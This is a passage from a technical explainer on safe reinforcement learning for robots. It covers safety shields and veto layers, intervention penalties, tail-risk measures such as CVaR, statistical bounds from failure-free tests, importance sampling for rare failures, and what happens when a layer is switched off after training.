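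Training with the shield lowered task cost by 39%, far more than any rule for choosing substitute actions did. The best rule closed only about 14% of the gap between adding the shield after training and training with it. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from what the policy learned without the shield. Some of the advantage of training with the shield may come from faster learning, since those agents didn't spend time exploring unsafe states.

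Penalising crashes during ordinary training was not an adequate substitute for a shield. With small penalties, unshielded agents had the lowest task cost but violated the safety requirement. Larger penalties reduced the violations but did not guarantee safety.

### Why a late layer disrupts a policy

A layer corrects actions only when they become unsafe, and by then the agent may already be on a bad route. Suppose a car reaches a fork where the left route crosses a hazard and earns 100, while the right route avoids it and earns 80. A policy trained without the layer learns to turn left. If the layer is then switched on, it stops the car at the edge of the hazard, and the car earns only 20.

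Turning left was the mistake, but the turn itself was safe, so even a perfect layer would allow it. A policy trained with the layer learns that turning left earns only 20, so it turns right.

A layer added after training can also put the robot in states that the policy rarely encountered while learning. The car in this example might never have stood still at the edge of a hazard before, so its policy may keep proposing the same blocked command.

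*FAITH* measured the effect of leaving the filter out of the policy's training. The standard method trains PPO on its own proposals and on the rewards that the filtered actions earn. When the filter was left out, the car's return on the Circle task was less than half the usual 19.20, and the standard deviation rose from 0.71 to 5.21. On the simpler task with an object on a line, the loss against the best safe controller grew from 1.27 to 11.08.

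The share of safe episodes also fell, from 100% to 98.44% on the Circle task and to 97.52% on the simpler one. A fixed, exact filter would have prevented this, but the filter in *FAITH* learns from stored experience while the policy trains. *FAITH* suggests that a policy that ignores the filter fills the stored experience with unsafe proposals, which makes a good filter harder to learn.

However, the policy and filter don't have to learn together. A new policy trained through a finished filter earned 18.46 on the Circle task, close to the original 19.20, and was safe in every episode. So a designer who already has a good filter can still gain by training a policy behind it.

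### Faster learning

Training with the layer can also save time, because the agent doesn't explore actions that would end in failure. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, protected agents started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as unprotected ones or faster. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that in earlier work, training with a filter made learning more efficient but only occasionally improved final performance.

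The size of the benefit depends on the task. Oh and colleagues found a smaller gain in learning speed on their Goal task than on Circle, and left a general account of convergence speed to future work. Protection may slow learning in some cases, because an unprotected agent can learn useful information about its environment from unsafe actions.

### Pulling proposals towards the filtered action

A newer method trains the policy to anticipate the filter without changing the reward. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, apply it to a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic estimates whether the robot will avoid a failure, such as a fall, over a short horizon. If the estimate is too low, the filter shifts the action in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. The correction is a differentiable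 formula, so the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action would change the filtered one.

Ju and colleagues add an *anticipation loss* to PPO's objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anticipate}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mu(s) - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2\big]$$

$\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$, and $\phi(s,a)$ is the filtered version of a proposal $a$ drawn from the policy. Training reduces the distance between the two, with a weight of 0.01 in the experiments.

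For a car policy with no random variation, the anticipation loss is 0.72 for (1.0, 1.0), 0.18 for (0.7, 0.7) and zero for any safe proposal. It therefore gives the policy a direction to move in, as a proportional penalty does. But a penalty lowers the return, so it can also lower the estimated value of a whole region near a hazard. The anticipation loss acts directly on the proposed action and doesn't lower that estimate.

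The loss pulls an unsafe proposal towards the filtered action, which may not be the most rewarding safe action, so PPO has to use the reward to find any better one. If the policy varies its actions at random, the loss is above zero even when every proposal is safe, which may discourage exploration.

Ju and colleagues report that under noisy actions and sudden pushes, the robot failed less often with their full method than with plain PPO or PPO with a different learned filter. They report no experiment that removes only the anticipation loss, so its share of the improvement is unknown. They also varied how far ahead the critic predicts, and a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic tended to be too cautious when conditions differed from training, which led to more interventions and lower returns.

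### When a penalty makes an agent timid

A penalty on interventions can teach an agent to avoid the task. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tested penalties with Safety Gym's Point robot in the Button task, using a shield that brakes the robot to a stop. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the shield did not change how often it intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its reward dropped sharply.

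In principle, penalizing interventions need not lower the best achievable return. If the layer would replace an unsafe command with a safe one, the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe one itself. But an agent that explores at random will sometimes cross the boundary when it works near a hazard, and a moving obstacle may force a stop whatever the agent proposes. Useful work near a hazard can therefore carry an expected penalty that standing still does not.

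Suppose the car can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Reward per episode | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Drive directly to the goal | 10 | 20 |
| Take a careful detour | 8 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty below 0.125 per veto, the direct route is still the best choice. Between 0.125 and 2, the detour is best, which is what the designer wants. Above 2, the car does best by standing still.

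The useful range of penalties can be much narrower early in training. A half-trained car might earn 5 per episode with 100 vetoes, so standing still scores higher once the penalty per veto exceeds 0.05. A penalty of 0.2 would work for a well-trained car but could prevent this one from ever reaching that level, because it would learn to stand still before it found the detour.

This may explain why a constant penalty worked so well for Krasowski and colleagues. Their pendulum and drone get the most reward when they hold steady at a point where the layer rarely needs to intervene, so avoiding vetoes and doing the task require much the same behaviour. In the Button task, by contrast, the robot has to cross a floor with moving obstacles. A penalty is more likely to make an agent too cautious when the reward lies close to danger. False alarms add to this risk because the agent is also penalised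 for safe proposals.

### Reducing emergency stops

Thumm and colleagues propose changing risky actions earlier, so that the shield brakes less often. In their setup, each action from the policy lasts for several shield checks, so the shield can let an action begin and then brake partway through. Their proactive methods check the whole action in advance, together with a braking manoeuvre at the end. If the check fails, proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection instead looks for the furthest point the robot can safely reach on a straight line towards its intended position. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot executes a neutral one, such as a zero command. The shield remains in place throughout.

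Thumm and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated robot arm that reaches for targets near a moving person. With the shield alone, emergency braking occurred on 2.5% of the policy's steps. Either proactive method reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. They also tried training a constrained algorithm, PID-Lagrangian, to keep emergency stops under a limit. On the arm task, it failed to find a policy that performed well and needed fewer stops, even after extensive tuning.

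In Safety Gym, proactive projection again cut emergency stops sharply and reduced return only slightly. Replacement was less effective there because its random search often failed to find an action that passed the check.

These figures count only emergency stops. They leave out steps where a proactive method replaces the proposed action with another, which are also interventions under the usual definition. The tenfold drop on the arm task means fewer sudden stops, which can be uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the robot's hardware. It doesn't show that the policy proposed fewer unsuitable actions or that the layer changed fewer of them.

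## Can a policy pass on average and still fail badly?

Suppose the car avoids every hazard for 39 episodes, then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one. Its mean cost is 1,000/40 = 25, which meets Safety Gym's usual limit. A car that spends 25 steps inside a hazard in every episode has the same mean cost.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, tells them apart. It is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

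$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here $C$ is the cost of an episode, and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest value $c$ for which at least a share $u$ of episodes have a cost of $c$ or less. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 40 episodes, CVaR is the average cost of the four highest-cost episodes. This is (1,000 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 250 for the first car, ten times the limit, and 25 for the second.

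No policy with a mean cost of 25 can have a higher CVaR than 250 at this setting. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole of the mean:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{J_c}{\alpha}$$

A limit on the mean guarantees nothing about the tail beyond this ceiling. The closer CVaR comes to ten times the mean, the larger the share of the cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes.

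A cap on the probability of a bad episode is a weaker check than CVaR. The first car exceeds a cost of 25 in only 2.5% of its episodes, so it would satisfy a rule that allows 5%, no matter how high the cost of the bad episode was. Ray and colleagues mention both kinds of constraint as possible extensions.

Many experimenters still report only means. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, gives the mean and standard deviation of episode cost across six seeds on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. That standard deviation measures variation between training runs, not between episodes. Six copies of the first car would each average close to 25 over a long enough evaluation, so the standard deviation across them would be close to zero.

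### The worst tenth of episodes in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured CVaR for five standard safe algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25, the same limit as for the mean. Only PointGoal1, the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, has results for all five algorithms.

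| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
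| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of the nine entries is tail-safe, and only one, CPO on PointGoal1, is safe on average. The other eight also exceed the mean limit, so a table of mean costs would be enough to rule them out.

A later experiment in the same study gives two more examples on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. CVaR here can be at most ten times the mean, and OQ-SAC reached that limit, allowing for rounding, so almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

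These three policies show that a low mean cost can hide a severe tail, but they earned almost nothing (returns of 2.9, 0.0 and −0.1), so nobody would have deployed them. A likely explanation is that a robot that has stopped pursuing its goal usually avoids hazards, but if it stops inside one, it collects cost until the time limit. Consistent with this, Tetteh and Fleming found that the highest-cost navigation episodes under OQ-SAC accumulated their cost over long stretches.

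### Trying to bring the tail down

Tetteh and Fleming then tested four families of stronger constraints, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- *Feasibility gating* trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In its main form, the policy pursues reward only where the critic predicts none.
- *Budget as state* lets the policy observe how much of the episode's cost limit remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the limit is spent.
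- A *tail-driven Lagrangian* raises the penalty on cost according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average one.
- A *quantile critic* predicts a whole distribution of future costs for each action, and the policy is penalised for the upper part of it.

None of them controlled the tail, even in runs where the agent gave up nearly all its reward. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families that target the tail directly had returns near zero and CVaRs between 200 and 420.

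The results were much better on tasks where a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with more adventurous exploration, was tail-safe on every seed for three of the four robots and on four of five seeds for the other. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC had a CVaR of 0 and a return of 2,868, while PPO-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 581 and a return of 3,146. OQ-SAC's return was about 9% lower, but it had trained for only half as long.

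OQ-SAC did not need its tail-aware critic to be tail-safe on HalfCheetah or Hopper, a one-legged robot. A version that penalised only the average predicted cost was also tail-safe on every seed, and on Hopper it earned more reward (1,246 against 877). Training SAC-Lagrangian with a lower limit on average cost, 10 or 5 instead of 25, also produced tail-safe policies on both robots, although with only one seed each.

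Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every HalfCheetah episode they examined, but in only 7% of episodes on PointButton1. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no reward.

A small experiment with PointGoal1 complicates this picture. OQ-SAC was trained with different numbers of hazards, using one seed for each. With eight hazards, only 34% of episodes were within the limit, but these earned an average reward of 27.7, slightly more than the 26.8 for all episodes. Safe driving therefore earned as much reward as unsafe driving, at least on the layouts where the robot managed it, which may have been the easier ones. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within the limit, but CVaR was still 116.2. The six episodes over the limit must have had an average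 cost of at least 177 to produce that figure.

This evidence is limited because each CVaR estimate depends on ten episodes, most results use three seeds, and the runs with stronger constraints used one seed per setting. Methods controlled the tail only on running tasks, so some other difference between running and navigation could be the cause. None of the methods was a veto layer. A perfect veto layer would make the tail zero by definition, but the study did not test how close a real one comes.

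### When the mean improves and the tail gets worse

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) measured how often cost becomes very high, using far more episodes per policy. They trained one policy per algorithm and task and ran it for 10,000 episodes under each test condition. The table shows results for TRPO-Lagrangian, trained with a cost limit of 25. Their threshold for an unsafe episode is a cost of 100. The noise is random error in the robot's observations, scaled to 5% of each sensor's range.

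| Task and condition | Return | Mean cost | Episodes above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2,881 | 29.8 | 0% |
| PointGoal1 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 2.1% |
| PointGoal1, uniform noise | 3.6 | 26.1 | 8.2% |
| PointGoal1, Gaussian noise | 2.3 | 31.8 | 11.2% |

The first two rows have almost the same mean cost, but the Ant policy never exceeded 100, while the Point policy exceeded it about once in 48 episodes. Adding uniform noise to the sensors lowered the Point robot's mean cost by 11% but made extreme episodes four times as common. Someone monitoring only the mean would conclude that the noise had made the robot safer.

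### Long unsafe stretches

CVaR ranks episodes by total cost, so it doesn't show how the unsafe steps are arranged within an episode. A measure from 2024, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps or EMCC, looks at the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. Three invented cars, all with a mean cost of 25, show what it adds:

| Unsafe steps | CVaR, worst 10% | Average longest run |
|---|---|---|
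| 25 separate steps in every episode | 25 | 1 |
| 25 steps in a row in every episode | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 steps in a row in one episode of 40 | 250 | 25 |

The first car leaves each hazard at once, while the second stays for a while. Averaging the longest runs still doesn't distinguish the second car from the third, so run length needs its own tail measure.

EMCC and cost rate can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one car takes 40 separate unsafe steps in every 1,000-step training episode, and another takes only 20, all in a row. The second car has the lower cost rate, 0.02 against 0.04, but its longest unsafe run averages 20 steps, compared with one for the first car.

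The number of consecutive unsafe steps matters when judging a veto layer. If the car enters a hazard and leaves after two steps, the layer or the policy reacted. If it stays for 200 steps without an intervention, the layer failed to detect the danger 200 times in a row. One long overload also damages an overheating motor more than many brief ones. But for collisions, 25 separate impacts can be worse than one long contact, so EMCC is not a universal measure of harm.

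A curve can preserve more than any single number. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a *violation-depth profile*:

$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{G_t \ge b\}\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the cost accumulated up to step $t$. Depth here means accumulated cost, not how far the robot is inside a hazard. The profile gives the discounted time that the policy spends with at least $b$ units of cost behind it. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the area under the curve equals the expected discounted cost, so very different curves can have the same average.

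A simpler version for whole episodes plots the share of episodes with a cost of at least $b$. For the first two cars in the table, the curve stays at 1 up to a cost of 25 and then drops to zero. For the third, it stays at 1/40 up to 1,000. The area under each curve is 25, but the third car's long, low curve shows the rare disaster.

### A graze and a crash both count as 1

All of these measures are calculated from the benchmark's cost signal, so they miss whatever it leaves out. Ray and colleagues defend counting all unsafe steps because equal sums of cost "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". But their default signal doesn't measure severity, and in the running tasks, exceeding the speed limit by 1% adds the same cost as doubling it.

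Adding one unit of cost for each unsafe step can rank episodes in the wrong order. Suppose one car parks with a wheel just inside a hazard for 25 steps, and another hits a vase at full speed and bounces away after one step. The first episode has a total cost of 25 and the second has a total cost of 1. If physical damage is what matters, CVaR doesn't help, because it averages only the highest-cost episodes and the crash isn't among them.

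Changing how costs are combined solves only part of the problem. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, a step's cost is the number of kinds of violation that occur on it, so hitting a vase while inside a hazard has a cost of 2, however severe the violations are. Measuring severity requires a physical quantity, such as impact speed or depth inside the hazard. An experimenter can log that quantity separately and report its worst values without changing the agent's training signal.

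A failed episode can also have a low total cost because it ends early. A robot that falls over after 50 steps, for example, collects no cost for the remaining 950. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if it exceeds the cost threshold or the robot fails its task. For PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, 2.0% of episodes exceeded the threshold, but 7.8% met at least one of the two criteria for failure.

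### What a clean test establishes

The car that fails once in 40 episodes would often complete a short test without a violation. The chance that ten episodes are all clean is $0.975^{10}$, or 78%, and the chance for 100 episodes is still 8%.

In general, if each episode fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ episodes are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

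$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, gives the bounds for 20 and 50 trials, and the same formula gives the others.

| Clean episodes | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

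A policy that completes 100 episodes without a failure can still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 33. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Any failure during testing raises the number of episodes needed. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

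Their Ant policy had no unsafe episodes in 10,000, which gave an upper bound of 0.04% on how often such episodes occur. This bound is slightly looser than 3/10,000 because they required 90% confidence across nine noise conditions at once. It covers only episodes with a cost above 100, their definition of unsafe. They also computed bounds for all failures, including failures at the task, under small deliberate disturbances. Averaged over the nine conditions, the bound was 3% with a cost threshold of 100 and 80% with a threshold of 25, the limit used in training.

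The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps don't count as 100,000 independent trials, because one wrong turn can make hundreds of consecutive steps unsafe. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Correlated trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the real bound is looser.

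The test episodes must also be new. If a designer keeps adjusting a veto threshold until 100 episodes run cleanly, those episodes no longer support the 3% bound, because the designer chose the threshold to fit them. The bound also covers only the conditions in the test. The sensor noise in *CORE-RL* shows how quickly the failure rate can change when those conditions change.

One way to get more from few failures is to fit a curve to the tail. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a result from extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follows

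$$\Pr(C - u \le x \mid C > u) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail dies away. Their method estimates both from the costlier episodes, then trains the policy so that a high quantile of cost stays within the limit, and they report significantly fewer violations during training.

They acknowledge that a few extreme values can sway the fit, and they reuse episodes from earlier policies to make it more stable. A fitted curve also extrapolates from moderate violations to severe ones. The car in the opening example has no moderate violations, so its 39 clean episodes can't be used to predict the fortieth.

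### Failures that trigger no veto

A veto layer's worst failures are the unsafe actions it lets through. The intervention log does not record them, and an episode in which an unsafe action got through can look like one of the layer's best.

Suppose a car without a veto layer incurs a cost of 60 in every episode. Adding a layer with a constraint critic prevents all violations except in one layout in 200. In that layout, the critic misclassifies a hazard as open floor, so the layer never intervenes and the car spends the whole episode inside the hazard, at a cost of 1,000. The mean cost falls to 5, well within the limit, and CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 50. A test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of missing that layout, in which case both the mean and CVaR are zero.

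The layer in this example greatly improved the average but concentrated all the remaining cost in rare episodes. Real layers may often do something similar. They remove the violations they detect. If the layer uses a critic that learned from examples, those tend to be the common violations, and the rest come from situations that were rare in its training data. Tail measures and long tests therefore probably matter more with a layer than without one.

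A clean record also tests the policy and the layer together. A careful policy might propose an unsafe action in only one episode in 50. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate of the combination is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the policy proposed an unsafe action in only about 60 of those episodes, so the layer could still fail in nearly 5% of such cases. If retraining later makes the policy propose unsafe actions in half its episodes, the combined failure rate could be as high as 2.4%, even though the layer is unchanged.

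Experimenters can find some of these failures by sorting test episodes by safety cost and checking how often the layer intervened in each. High cost with many interventions suggests that the layer detected the danger but acted too late or corrected it poorly. High cost with few interventions suggests that the layer missed the danger. This check needs a cost signal that doesn't come from the critic, because otherwise the same error that stopped the layer from intervening would also keep the violation out of the score.

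### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard evaluation detects rare catastrophes so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety, and proposed adversarial testing instead. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) distinguishes two aims for such tests. *Falsification* looks for individual failures, while *failure probability estimation* measures how likely failures are.

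Falsification can find failures that random tests miss. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the test scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's position estimate. Both methods found rare failures, but random sampling found none. The study then looked for common patterns in the noise that led to failure, which are more useful for repairs than a list of separate crashes.

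For a veto layer, the search should target cases where cost is high and the layer does not intervene. A search for high cost alone may keep returning to states where no safe action exists, and those states are of little use for finding what the layer fails to detect.

A failure found this way proves that the combination can fail, but not how often it will. Estimating the rate requires a correction for the unusual test conditions. *Importance sampling* draws test scenarios $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that makes failure more likely than under the real distribution $p$, and then weights each failure by how much the test exaggerated its scenario:

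$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a narrow gap between two hazards appears in 1 layout in 10,000, and the car enters a hazard in 20% of those layouts. The true failure rate is 2 in 100,000, so random testing would need 50,000 episodes to produce one failure on average. If a tester instead runs 1,000 episodes and puts the gap in 500 of them, about 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of about 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000.

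Testing real robots could also take far fewer runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs for one expected failure and 280,000 for a hundred. A test of 50 runs would have less than a 2% chance of containing any failure.

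However, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance sampling needs many examples of failure before it can learn a good test distribution, and a tester of a nearly safe system lacks those examples. Long episodes are also a problem if the tester alters the conditions at every step, because each episode's weight is then a product of many ratios, and a few episodes with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Altering only the starting layout avoids this problem but cannot produce failures that depend on later disturbances.

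The most serious danger is a failure region that the search never finds. Suppose the car also crashes every time it meets a certain arrangement of vases, which appears in 1 layout in 10,000. The true failure rate is now 12 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about this arrangement, and the 500 episodes with ordinary layouts have only a 5% chance of including it. The estimate will usually be about 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that such an estimate can also look precise, because its apparent error is calculated only from the failures the tester found.

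Those 500 ordinary episodes are the only evidence about failures outside the narrow gap. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate of 2 in 100,000. To lower the bound, the tester needs either more ordinary episodes or a model that rules out other ways to fail.

Some researchers seek such guarantees for a narrower claim. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests sets of starting states that a designer believes are safe, and develops an estimator with error bounds that hold for a finite number of samples. Many veto layers rely on such a set, so a tester could focus on states the layer classes as safe, especially those near the edge of the set, where a small error in the layer's model matters most.

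## What happens when the veto layer is switched off?

A policy trained with a veto layer never experiences the accidents that the layer prevents, so it may not learn to avoid them. The on/off condition removes the layer after training to test whether the policy learned to avoid those accidents.

### Why an unsafe proposal can look as good as a safe one

Suppose a robot stands beside a drop and can propose either "forward" or "stop". Going forward would be fatal, so the layer always replaces it with "stop". With the layer on, the two proposals have the same value:

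$$Q_\phi(s,\text{forward}) = r(s,\text{stop}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\text{stop}] = Q_\phi(s,\text{stop})$$

Training therefore does not favor "stop". If the learner ends up choosing each proposal half the time, the robot is safe with the layer on, but half of its choices at the drop are fatal with the layer off. A robot that reaches such a drop five times in an episode would survive all five with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

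A learner might also settle on one of the two proposals. One training run could then produce a robot that always stops, while another with a different random seed produces one that always walks over the edge. Both robots would score the same with the layer on.

The odds can also be worse than even. "Forward" is the best action on most of the floor, and a neural network tends to extend what it learned there to similar states, including the edge. The layer also keeps the robot out of some dangerous states, so the policy gets no practice in them.

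A penalty on vetoed proposals breaks the tie, though a small one can get lost among other variations in reward.

The theorem about perfect filters covers only policies that run through the same filter they trained with, so it doesn't rule out this kind of dependence.

### Docking a spacecraft without the layer

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten seeds for each combination of task, algorithm, layer and training method. They then tested every policy 100 times with the layer on and off. In the simplest task, the agent keeps a pendulum upright. In the other two, it steers a spacecraft from at least 100 m away to within 20 m of another, arriving at no more than 0.2 m/s. The spacecraft moves in two or three dimensions, and the layer enforces a speed limit that drops as the spacecraft gets closer.

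The table shows the share of successful episodes for agents trained with PPO. Their veto layer simulates a backup controller and uses replacement. The penalty applies to each step where the layer intervenes.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
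| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Switching off the veto layer did not hurt the pendulum agents, except those trained with PPO on executed actions instead of their own proposals. Once trained, the other agents never needed the layer to intervene. In this task, agents can learn safe behaviour from the reward alone. Without the layer, the PPO agents trained on executed actions dropped the pendulum after an average of 65 steps out of a possible 200.

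In docking, speed and safety conflict. The reward for getting closer comes sooner if the spacecraft flies fast, and without a penalty the agent has little reason to slow down before the layer makes it. In 2D docking, the penalty reduced the drop but didn't remove it. The penalty was 0.001 per step, so the 108 interventions in an average episode subtracted about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. But the same penalty nearly eliminated interventions in 3D docking, so its size can't be the whole explanation. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

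Their results also suggest that agents can depend on the layer without having trained with it, although they write that only agents trained with it can. In 2D docking, agents that trained without the layer or a speeding penalty succeeded in 73% of episodes when the layer was added and in 27% without it. That drop is nearly as large as the one from 92% to 34%. Agents that trained without the layer but were penalized for speeding succeeded in 91% of episodes with it and 93% without it.

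Neither group trained without a penalty had learned to obey the speed limit, and the layer compensated for this in both. So training with the layer had not made an otherwise safe policy unsafe. To find out whether training with the layer caused a policy to depend on it, an experimenter has to compare on/off with off/off.

### Differences between seeds, layers and algorithms

Hamilton and colleagues attribute much of the variation to chance. They report that only some agents in the affected groups became dependent, and that with different seeds, different agents would probably have done so. This fits the example of the drop, where the learner can settle on either proposal.

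They cite the larger standard deviations with the layer off as evidence, but for success rates these don't measure variation between seeds. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so a mean of 0.34 always comes with a standard deviation of 0.47. It would be the same whether every agent docked about a third of the time or a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. Success rates for each seed would distinguish the two cases.

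The type of layer also mattered. The next table gives PPO's success rates in 2D docking with three other layers. Two of them use a precomputed safe set instead of simulating a backup, and two use projection instead of replacement.

| Layer | No penalty, on | No penalty, off | Penalty, on | Penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, precomputed set | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Projection, precomputed set | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
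| Projection, simulated backup | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend replacement with a precomputed set. Agents trained this way with the penalty docked equally well when the veto layer was switched off, and they exceeded the speed limit on only about one step per episode.

Its small drop without the penalty is less impressive than it looks. When the layer was off, those agents were speeding on about 155 of 230 steps. Their average return, which includes a deduction for speeding, was −18.3 with the layer off and −22.5 with it on. This suggests the layer left much of the speeding uncorrected, in which case switching it off would change little.

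Success rates also understate how much the agents in the projection rows depend on the layer. Without it, the penalised agents still docked in about four out of five episodes, but they were speeding on roughly 40% of steps. An on/off test should therefore report violations as well as success.

Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. However, SAC agents succeeded in at most 6% of 2D docking episodes under any condition, so their success rate could hardly fall. Their average return with the backup-simulating layer was 0.5, and it fell to −49 when the layer was switched off. By that measure, they depended on the layer at least as much as the PPO agents did. The reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind, which may explain why SAC did so badly.

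### Snake without its shield

A penalty doesn't always close the gap. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. As the agent's snake approaches a crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision in each corridor the snake could take next and blocks those that are too dangerous.

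Some agents trained without a shield and some with one. Others trained with an *informed shield*, which also gives the agent a penalty of 100, the same as for losing the game, for every blocked corridor, even those it didn't try to enter. The strict version blocks any corridor with a collision risk above 1%, and the lenient version blocks only those above 50%. The table shows wins in 1,000 games by agents whose reward encouraged them to attack the other snake.

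| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

The four agents performed about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had trained without it won the most games when it was switched off. Here, unlike in docking, shielded training left the policy worse than ordinary training did. This is probably because the unprotected snake lost 100 points for each crash and no shield limited how often it crashed, so it had a strong signal to learn from.

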